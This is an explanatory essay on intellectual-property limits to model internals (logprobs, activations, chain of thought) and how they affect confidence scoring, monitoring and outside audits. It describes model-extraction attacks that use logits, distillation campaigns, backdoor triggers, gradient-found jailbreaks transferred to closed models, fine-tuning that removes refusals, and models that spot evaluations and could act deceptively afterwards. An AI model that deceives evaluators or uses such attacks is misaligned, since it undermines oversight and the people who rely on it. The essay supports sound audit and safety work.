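# Intellectual-property restrictions on model internals and their effect on monitoring and confidence estimation

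## What a model's internal states are and what outsiders can see

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time, through a very long calculation. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal states. Most of the strongest models are commercial products that run on their developers' own machines. Customers send and receive text through an application programming interface (API), but the company keeps most of the internal states private as intellectual property. This matters to outsiders who need to judge how often a model errs, because several standard methods for estimating confidence in an answer, and for monitoring a model for bad behaviour, rely on those numbers.

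An insurer might buy access to such a model to sort claim letters by cause of damage. The insurer is then a deployer, an organisation that builds on a model it did not make. If ten thousand letters arrive in a week and staff can check only about a thousand labels by hand, an engineer has to decide which of the model's labels to accept automatically. To do that, she needs a number for each label and a cut-off. Depending on the model, she may get only the label, or also a confidence score, which is supposed to measure how likely the label is to be right.

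A deployer wrote on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, that moving from GPT-4o to the newer gpt-5-mini had forced their team to delete the setting that returned token probabilities. The deployer asked whether anyone knew another way to score confidence.

### One input, step by step

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the letter into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, gives the example of "encoded", which might become "en", "code" and "d". The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through its layers in turn. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and puts out a new vector for every token. This vector is the layer's activation, or hidden state, at that token. With 60 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers (invented but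 realistic figures), a letter of 500 tokens produces 30,000 activations, or 150 million numbers, before the model writes its first word.

To choose the next token the model takes the last layer's activation at the last position and multiplies it by a large matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

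pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens (real ones hold tens of thousands or more) and the insurer's model had read a letter about a flooded kitchen:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
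|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.786 | −0.24 |
| fire | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.175 | −1.74 |
| theft | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.039 | −3.24 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, called the logprob, which is how APIs usually report it. The system then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "water" about 79% of the time. It adds the token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one until the answer is complete.

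Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces, so a full list of logprobs contains everything in the logits except that constant. In the table, the gap between "water" and "fire" is 1.5 in both columns. Developers can also often set a temperature, a number by which the system divides all logits before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits in the table become 8, 5 and 2, and the probability of drawing "water" rises from 0.79 to 0.95, even though the letter and the model's ranking of the causes are the same. A token probability is the chance that the system will emit that token next, and only checking can show whether it also tracks how often the label is right.

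Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. This is a passage of reasoning in ordinary words, generated token by token in the same loop as the answer. A person can read it, unlike activations or logits, but companies tend to withhold it too.

### Where a confidence score can come from

The easiest confidence estimates to obtain require only the model's text output. The engineer can ask the model for a label and a percentage confidence, or she can send the same letter ten times and count how often the model returns the same label. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) surveys these methods alongside two families that require more access, one using token probabilities and the other using the model's internal states.

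Token probabilities are simplest to use when the answer is one choice from a fixed list. The usual uncertainty score is then 1 minus the highest probability, which for the flooded kitchen is 1 − 0.786 = 0.214. Free text is harder because, as Kang and colleagues point out, a language model produces a new distribution at every step and the set of possible answers has no fixed bounds, so there is no single distribution from which to take the maximum. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the exact wording, but a twenty-token answer in which every token has probability 0.95 then scores only 0.36, and a longer answer scores lower still. Hidden reasoning can also distort the score, because each token's probability is conditional on all the text before it. If the chain of thought has already concluded "water", the model may give that word a probability close to 1 even if the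 reasoning was bad.

The third source is the activations. To use them an engineer trains a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations. She runs a few thousand letters with known causes through the model, saves the activation h from a chosen layer each time, notes whether the label was right, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

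comes out near 1 for right labels and near 0 for wrong ones. The same recipe works for other properties, for instance whether a request is malicious, as long as somebody has labelled examples. Running a probe on each new letter is cheap, since the model has to compute h anyway.

A monitor is a program that observes a deployed model and flags outputs or actions likely to be wrong or harmful. It can include a probe, or it can be a second language model that reads the first model's answers, or its chain of thought where available.

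A deployer's access determines how many of these sources she can use. The field has three rough terms for levels of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as logprobs. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would change if the internal numbers changed slightly). With black-box access, the engineer can use only the stated percentage and the repeated samples. If the company adds logprobs, she can also use the token probabilities, but she still cannot train a probe. For that she needs the activations themselves, or a company willing to train and run the probe for her.

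Authors draw the boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access slightly differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed access scheme for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. It classes a view of some inner activations as grey-box access and reserves white-box for the ability to see and change everything. It also lists the raw chain of thought as something an evaluator may receive with only black-box access. The large companies do not give paying customers the raw chain of thought, so in this respect a deployer has less than the scheme's lowest level of pre-release access.

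### What makes a score good

Suppose the engineer does get a score. It can be good or bad in two respects, and the two are easy to confuse.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A perfectly calibrated score S satisfies

P(answer is right | S = s) = s for every value s,

so that among all labels with a score of 0.8, four in five are right. Real scores miss this by some margin. A common way to measure the miss is to sort N checked answers into bins by score and take the weighted average gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin, the expected calibration error:

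ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and the sum runs over the bins.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S_right > S_wrong) + ½ P(S_right = S_wrong)

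If three right labels score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

A score can be well calibrated without ranking labels well, and vice versa. If the model is right on 90 per cent of letters and attaches 0.9 to every label, the score is perfectly calibrated across all the letters, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't help decide which letters to send to a clerk. Halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. An engineer with enough checked examples can adjust a well-ranked score to match observed accuracy, but this adjustment can't create a ranking the score lacks. Without checked examples,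 she can't measure either property, however many internal signals she receives.

### Secrecy and opacity

People who complain that a model is a "black box" may mean that the company withholds the model's internal numbers (secrecy) or that nobody knows how to interpret them (opacity). A contract, a law or a change of company policy can end secrecy, but overcoming opacity requires research.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and read its every activation and logit. Yet Dobriban, who reviews statistical methods for making generative models more reliable, mostly does not use those numbers even when they are available, and gives as one reason that such networks are so complicated that the internal information is hard to use. An engineer who inspects such a model finds 5,000 unlabelled numbers per layer and token. A probe partly addresses this difficulty by learning from examples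 which direction in those numbers is associated with wrong labels, but it detects only one property at a time and does not explain why the property is there.

Signals from inside a model differ in how easy they would be to interpret if companies released them. A logprob is the log of the chance of one token coming next, and a deployer can start using it as soon as a company returns it. Raw chain of thought is in plain language, but access alone does not show whether it faithfully reflects the calculation that led to the answer. Activations are the hardest to interpret, and most deployers could use them only with labelled data and some skill. The practical argument for access is therefore strongest for the signals that are easiest to interpret, and these have been disappearing from commercial interfaces.

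### What the commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, return no logprobs. *Using GPT-6.2* requires developers moving to these models to remove the logprob and temperature settings from their requests. For the slightly older GPT-6 family, *Using GPT-6* requires them to remove the logprob settings whenever reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. It seems, then, that a deployer who wants token probabilities from this family has to use a model other than the strongest and switch its reasoning off, which presumably reduces accuracy on difficult letters.

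A model can fail to return logprobs even when the setting for them is supported. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used logprobs to measure confidence in classification labels, much like the insurer, found that those two models stopped returning them when the answer was requested in a fixed data format. OpenAI's API reference, *Create a model response*, still lists the logprobs field, so the listing doesn't show which models return them.

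In July 2025, Google announced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, included the line "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." That was an overstatement, since a logprob shows the result of a token choice and very little of how the model reached it. Some time later a developer reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests which had worked until that day now produced an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that it was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply does not mention Gemini 4. J_Kvt reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Another developer noticed, in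 *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that the settings for Google's newer programming interface had no logprob fields.

Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models describes responses made up of text, an optional summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block. None of the sample responses in Anthropic's *Thinking* has a field for log probabilities.

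The three companies have nearly the same policy on chain of thought. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models but offers a summary to developers who request one, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5. Google offers "thought summaries" for Gemini 2.5 and later models but warns that some responses may contain no thoughts, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*. Anthropic is the most explicit, stating that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and its other recent models return no reasoning text by default, and developers must opt in to receive a summary.

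Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries instead, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells Claude. Anthropic says it made this change to prevent misuse. A different model writes the summary, so a deployer's monitor that reads only the summary will miss any slip in the original reasoning that the summary obscures. Deployers can't reliably get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer, because several recent Claude models may refuse such a request under a category named "reasoning_extraction".

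OpenAI publishes the raw chain of thought for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells other companies that host the model how to pass the reasoning through, and says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

Customers of the closed models receive some form of the reasoning, but it is encrypted. Anthropic sends the full chain of thought this way with each thinking block, and the deployer must return it unchanged when the model is in the middle of using tools. OpenAI has a similar encrypted item, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a "signature" that holds an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state. The insurer can store these blocks for years but cannot read them. She can learn how long the reasoning was, because OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens and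 all three companies charge for them. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer could not see 86 per cent of the output she was billed for.

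## The case for keeping internals secret

Commercial developers usually give two reasons for withholding technical detail. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes both from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which cites "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Training is expensive, and a company that reveals how its model works helps rivals who did not pay for the training. A model is also easier to attack when attackers know more about it.

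These reasons apply most obviously to the weights, since anyone who has them has the model. Logprobs and activations are only by-products of running the model, so the case for hiding them too depends on how much a rival could learn from them and how well the law would protect the company if a rival tried.

### What counts as a trade secret

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gave the member states their first common definition of a trade secret, as Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, points out. Information has to meet three conditions:

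- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The American definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), is close to this. Its present wording dates from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

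A model's weights easily fit both definitions. A single logprob is a harder case, because the probability of "water" for one claim letter is worth almost nothing to a rival. A company would probably have to argue that logprobs are valuable in bulk, or that someone could work out a secret from them. The directive covers unauthorised copying of files from which a trade secret "can be deduced", but a customer who receives a logprob through the API is authorised to have it.

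The steps a company takes to protect a trade secret need not always succeed. *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, concludes from a case involving a security breach that a holder must show reasonable efforts, not a perfect record. US prosecutors likewise must prove that the owner took reasonable measures, but not that nobody ever disclosed the secret, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, guidance on jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

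Publication is much more serious than a contained breach. Once competitors know the information, it no longer meets the first condition, and no court can make them forget it. Under the directive's preamble, courts should not enforce an order against someone if the information became public through no fault of theirs. A company that sent activations to thousands of customers would therefore rely on every one of them to keep the activations secret, since a single leak could end that secrecy permanently.

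A company can share a secret with people bound to confidentiality and still keep its trade-secret protection, because a recipient who breaks a confidentiality agreement acts unlawfully under the directive. What outside assessors may then publish is disputed, and some laws compel disclosure. Trade-secret law is therefore a good reason not to publish internal states, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement.

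### Patents and contracts

A patent gives a company the right to stop others from using an invention, even if they came up with it independently. In return, the inventor has to describe it publicly, and the right expires, usually after twenty years. IPPT's *Trade Secrets*, a legal reference page, explains that someone with a new manufacturing method can either patent the process and disclose enough for others to carry it out, or keep it secret.

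AI companies also have reason to choose secrecy because patents may be hard to get and enforce. Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, argues that an AI algorithm is unlikely to qualify for a US patent because patent law treats mathematical formulas as abstract ideas. A company might patent its training method or the architecture of the surrounding system, though Tschider notes serious obstacles there too. Even with a patent, the company would struggle to tell whether a rival was using the method on private machines.

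One weakness of secrecy is that it gives no exclusive right. Under the directive, anyone may independently discover the same information, and may study or test a product they lawfully have unless a valid duty forbids it. According to its preamble, reverse engineering is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed". The US definition of "improper means" also excludes reverse engineering.

Companies fill this gap with their terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer the model or use its outputs to build a competing one. In the EU, a customer who uses a trade secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use also violates trade-secret law. The US statute is less clear. It counts breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as improper means, but has no matching exception for contracts that forbid reverse engineering.

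A contract deters an insurer with a registered office and a reputation, but it does little against someone who opens accounts under false names from another country. Because the API sends both of them the same numbers, a company might remove a signal from the interface altogether instead of relying on its terms of use.

### How outputs reveal a model's width

In 2024 two groups of researchers showed that logits, which look harmless one at a time, together reveal part of a model's design. The reason lies in the last step of the calculation, where the model multiplies its final activation h by a matrix W to get the logits z:

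z = W h

The length of h, written d, is the model's hidden size, or width. A large model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a d of a few thousand. Its output is a list of 100,000 logits that can vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

The smallest possible case has d = 1 and three tokens. Suppose W is the column (4, 2.5, 1) and h is a single number. A letter about a flooded kitchen gives h = 1, and two other letters give h = 2 and h = −1.

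| h | Logits (water, fire, theft) | Logits minus their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 0, −1.5 |
| 2 | 8, 5, 2 | 3, 0, −3 |
| −1 | −4, −2.5, −1 | −1.5, 0, 1.5 |

Each set of logits is a point in three-dimensional space, and all three points lie on one straight line through the origin. Any further letter the insurer sends will also give her a point on that line. With d = 2, the points would lie in a plane, and any third output would be a weighted sum of two independent earlier ones.

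For the general case, put n outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the corresponding activations as the columns of H. Then

Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ d.

The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. It grows as outputs accumulate and stops at d, the model's width, if the inputs are varied enough and W itself has rank d. An outsider can therefore learn the width from where the rank stops growing, without seeing any activations.

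APIs return logprobs instead of logits, but the two differ only by a constant. Subtracting the mean removes it, so both give the last column of the table, and those points also lie on a line. Rounding is a bigger problem because no column is then an exact sum of the others. Researchers therefore compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction, and look for the place where they fall almost to zero.

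In the toy model, "water" gets the highest logit whenever h is positive and "theft" whenever h is negative, so "fire" can never have the highest logit alone. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) points out that an outsider could use the geometry of the outputs to find such tokens in a real model.

### The two papers of 2024

Finlayson and colleagues first checked the method on open models from the Pythia family, where the singular values dropped at exactly the known width. They then collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000, and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. This is an upper limit, because faulty outputs can only raise the apparent width. For instance, 504 corrupt outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. The researchers put the true width at about 4,096, an informed guess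 that also relies on developers usually choosing powers of two.

Carlini and colleagues, working at the same time and with OpenAI's permission, went further on two older models, ada and babbage. For under $20, they recovered the entire last matrix W for both and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed the number and asked them not to publish it.

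The whole matrix W can't be determined exactly from outputs, because doubling W and halving h leaves the outputs unchanged. In the toy model, W = (8, 5, 2) with h = 0.5 gives the same logits as W = (4, 2.5, 1) with h = 1. In a real model the ambiguity is an unknown d × d matrix, so Carlini and colleagues recovered W only up to that transformation.

Carlini's and Finlayson's groups both relied on a setting that let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Combining this setting with logprobs let them rebuild the model's complete outputs. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The defences suggested in Carlini and colleagues' paper included removing the setting, refusing requests that combined it with logprobs, and adding noise to the logits. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI had made the method expensive but not impossible.

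The episode gives developers good reason for caution. Two ordinary features disclosed a number that OpenAI still wanted to keep private, and nobody can be sure what the next feature would disclose. Activations would reveal more. The length of a final-layer activation is d, so d would not need to be estimated, and anyone with d independent activations and their matching logits could solve Q = W H for W exactly.

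A company that wants to protect its trade secrets also has some legal reason to stop its API from revealing a model's width. If anyone can work out the width from ordinary API responses for a few hundred dollars, a court might decide that it is "readily ascertainable" and therefore not a trade secret.

### How serious the leak is

Someone who knows a model's width is still very far from having the model. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models of that width have about that many. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the last matrix would hold about 410 million of them, or 6 per cent. The rest are behind many non-linear layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack beyond the last layer. They also found no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. They were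 concerned that outsiders had extracted any exact parameters at all, and that later attacks might extract more.

The papers also give little support for withdrawing logprobs in particular. Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits without any logprobs, at greater cost, as long as customers could adjust the logits. Finlayson and colleagues judged that removing this ability would work, because nobody knew how to rebuild full outputs without it. The 2024 evidence therefore suggests that a company could have stopped customers from adjusting logits while still returning the logprobs of the top few tokens, which the insurer needs. However, Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might allow new attacks.

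Finlayson and colleagues call the leak a feature, because customers can use it to check which model they are getting. The line in the toy example depends only on W. If the vendor rewrites its hidden instructions to the model, h changes and the outputs move along the same line. If the vendor substitutes a model with W = (4, 1, 2.5), the flooded-kitchen input might give centred logits of 1.5, −1.5 and 0. These are not on the old line, so a single output is enough to detect the change. In a test on saved versions of a small Pythia model, an output from one version fitted that version but not the one before or after it.

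The check would be useful to the insurer. An error rate she measured in March describes the model she was using then, so she would want to know if the vendor had replaced it by June. It would show that something had changed but not whether the labels had got worse, so she would still need to examine a fresh sample by hand. The check also requires complete outputs, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models no longer return even the top few logprobs.

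### Distillation

Most of the current argument for secrecy concerns distillation, in which a company asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student learns more from each answer when the answer comes with extra signals. The insurer's label is only "water", but the probabilities also show that the model rated fire more than four times as likely as theft. A raw chain of thought shows the intermediate steps, which the student can learn to imitate.

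In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The White House made a broader accusation in April, which Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI then issued a formal advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, breaching the developers' terms of use and saving considerable time and money. They listed the extraction of chains of thought among the more advanced tactics.

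The economic argument for secrecy is that a company has less reason to keep paying for research if a rival can acquire much of its model's ability for the price of API calls. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites a sponsor of the bill who made this point, calling it "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead. However, Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, thinks the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, which would limit what a rival gains by copying.

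The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" but object to its scale and the breach of terms. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the American companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their own use of other people's work. These lawsuits weaken the companies' moral position more than their commercial one.

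The agencies' list of copied models suggests that hiding internal states provides limited protection. DeepSeek distilled Claude 3.7, which showed customers its full reasoning, but it also distilled Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which return only summaries. StepFun used GPT-5 Mini, the model for which the deployer on OpenAI's forum had to give up logprobs. Evidently, plain text was worth collecting. Hiding the reasoning may still make copying slower or the copies worse, and the interest in chains of thought suggests that they are valuable to copyists. The advisory's summary of tactics contains nothing comparable about token probabilities, so the case for withholding logprobs to prevent copying is weaker.

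One of the proposed defences could harm honest customers. The agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, and *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they want this done without telling the user. Hsiao adds that the advice concerns requests developers are highly confident are malicious. But the advisory's warning signs include new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. An insurer who opens an account and sends ten thousand letters ten times each, to see how often the labels agree, would show both signs. If the developer flagged her by mistake, her error rate would rise, and she would find out only by checking labels by hand.

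### Letting the developer run the monitors

A developer can accept that internal signals are useful for monitoring and still refuse to share them, arguing that it can do the monitoring itself. It already has the activations that a probe needs, and it could give customers one number per answer, such as a 0.93 probability that the label is right, instead of thousands of activations. It also knows when it has updated the model and needs to retrain the probe, which a customer may not know.

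Providing a score instead of the activations is a reasonable answer to much of the demand for access. The insurer doesn't need to see the activations if somebody competent turns them into a score, and she can test that score against the thousand labels her staff check each week. A copyist would also learn far less from a single score per answer than from the activations behind it, although a company would have to watch for people collecting scores in bulk.

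The developer doesn't know which of the insurer's labels are wrong. To get a probe for errors in sorting claim letters, the insurer would have to send the developer a few thousand checked letters, including whatever policyholders wrote in them, or settle for a general-purpose probe trained on other tasks. The developer may also have other priorities. A monitor that catches people asking for help with a cyberattack protects the developer's reputation, but it doesn't help an insurer whose water claims are labeled as theft. The responses from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described earlier also don't include a score of this kind, so the insurer can't yet use one.

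## The case for outside access, and the case that testing outputs is enough

A developer that runs its own monitors also decides what they look for and how much to tell customers about the monitors' mistakes. Many researchers who test AI models want outsiders to be able to look for themselves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed case for this in audits, where an outside body, the assessor, examines a model or its developer for risks and reports on them. As far as the public knew at the time, assessors of the strongest commercial models had worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs.

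These assessors have a wider job than the insurer. They look for dangerous abilities and hidden faults as well as everyday mistakes, so an argument that they need internal access doesn't automatically apply to every paying customer.

### What black-box tests can miss

A language model accepts so many possible inputs that nobody can try more than a tiny share of them. Suppose the insurer's model goes badly wrong on one letter in 10,000. If the engineer checks n letters chosen at random, the chance that she sees no such failure is

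(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

For 1,000 letters, which take her staff a week to check, this comes to about 0.90. She would need to check about 30,000 letters, which would take thirty weeks, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

One misfiled letter in 10,000 may not matter much to an insurer, but it matters more if someone can cause the failure on purpose. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger phrase. A fraudster who knows the phrase will put it in every letter, so its rarity in last month's post doesn't protect the insurer. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

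They add that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". The insurer usually assumes that next week's letters will resemble this week's. If so, a random sample gives her a sound estimate of the average error rate, but the assumption fails if somebody is writing letters to fool the model.

Black-box tests can also mislead. The results depend on which questions the assessor thought to ask, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself is little help. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations tend not to match the model's actual reasoning. An assessor also can't test the parts of a hosted system separately. If a letter about arson comes back without a label, the engineer can't tell whether the model refused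 it or a filter blocked it before it reached the model.

Models that recognise tests make these problems worse. Gasser (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, cites direct evidence that the most advanced models can tell when someone is evaluating them and for what purpose. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and act differently afterwards, and concludes that outside assessors need white-box access.

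The insurer can guard against this fairly well by letting the model label real letters as usual and choosing afterwards which ones to check, so there is no separate test for the model to recognise. The problem is much more serious for an assessor who examines a model before its release, because there is no real traffic to sample.

### What weights, activations and gradients allow

Gradients help an assessor search for failures by showing which small changes to the input bring the model closer to a mistake. With images, an algorithm can adjust every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. Text is harder because one word can't be changed gradually into another, but an algorithm can still use gradients to choose promising word substitutions and then try them. Attacks found this way often look like gibberish, and a person guessing at prompts would be very unlikely to find them.

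Outsiders can get some of this benefit without access to a model's internals. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack an open-weight model, then trying the same text on the closed one. Casper and colleagues take this as evidence of how strong white-box methods are. It also means that secrecy did not stop outsiders from using those methods, though an attack developed on one model won't always work on another.

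Access to activations lets an assessor change the numbers inside the model directly, without first finding a text that would produce them. This makes some failures easier to provoke. But there may be no text that would produce the altered activations, in which case the failure would never occur in use.

Assessors with access to activations can also train classifiers on them, called probes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. To show that it doesn't, an assessor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which it doesn't seem to. An assessor with activations can train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the activations don't contain that information, the model can't be acting on it, which is stronger evidence than any number of conversations without apparent flattery.

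The example works better in principle than in practice. A model that has just read "I'm a liberal" will almost certainly represent that fact in its activations, so finding it there doesn't show that it affects the answer. If the classifier doesn't find it, the assessor may have chosen a poor classifier. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

An assessor who has the weights, or an interface that allows retraining, can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the ability to fulfill them often survives, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove the refusals almost completely. Fine-tuning therefore gives an assessor a better idea of what a model could do if its safeguards failed. That is useful to a government worried about a stolen or modified model,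 but much less so to an insurer that uses a model to sort letters.

### What documents and training data add

Casper and colleagues also want assessors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results. This often provides information that activations cannot. An assessor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country knows which biases to test for first. Internal test results show where the developer has already looked, so the assessor can look elsewhere. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

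The insurer would also have a more ordinary use for training data, which is to check whether a model was trained on her test letters. If she tests several models on a public collection of claim letters and one of them was trained on it, that model's high score is weak evidence of how it will do on new letters. She could avoid the problem by testing on her own unpublished letters, but an assessor comparing models for the general public may not have any.

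### How logprobs save samples

Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, made a more modest request in the access scheme they published in January 2026. Its middle level gives assessors logprobs, so they can directly estimate how a model's performance is distributed instead of repeatedly sampling its answers.

The saving is easy to work out for a multiple-choice test. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, and suppose an assessor draws N questions at random from a large pool. If she samples one answer to each, the variance of the average score is

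Var(p)/N + mean of p(1 − p)/N.

The first term reflects luck in which questions she drew, and the second in which answers the model gave. With logprobs she can read p for each question, so the second term disappears.

Suppose p is 0.9 for half the questions in the pool and 0.5 for the other half. Then Var(p) is 0.04 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.17. With 400 questions and one sampled answer each, the standard error is √(0.21/400), or about 2.3 percentage points. With logprobs, it is √(0.04/400), or 1 point. Matching that with one sampled answer per question would take 2,100 questions.

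With logprobs, an assessor can need far fewer samples to detect rare outputs. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting its reply with a forbidden word, an assessor would have to sample about 100,000 replies on average to see it once. A single logprob of −11.5 would show that probability, provided the developer returned it for that word and not just for the few most likely words.

These gains shrink when a model reasons before it answers, because the assessor then has to sample many chains of thought anyway. Logprobs also don't supply the correct answers, so the insurer still needs her clerks.

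Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already offer this middle level of access without serious security risks. They acknowledged that logprobs can reveal a model's width, but argued that controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements would address most of the risk. They also thought logprobs could partly make up for short deadlines. The outside assessors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with it, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Full white-box access was more speculative because, by their account, no outside assessor had yet tried it on a closed model.

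By September 2026 several of the same researchers wanted more than a better interface. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving assessors employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, because some risks depend on how the company uses its models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case, though Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself. Companies have begun to accept part of the argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company will show selected assessors some safety information that is too commercially sensitive to publish. An insurer would benefit only from what those assessors published.

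### Qualifying a part whose design is secret

People who think output testing is enough can point to how industry buys components. A boiler maker may need a pressure sensor from a supplier who won't disclose the circuit. The boiler maker's engineers can still learn how the sensor performs in a boiler by a process called qualifying the part. They write down the pressures and temperatures the sensor will be exposed to, test a batch across that range and a little beyond it, and set a limit on how far the readings may drift. They also test a few sensors from each later delivery, and the contract requires the supplier to announce any design change.

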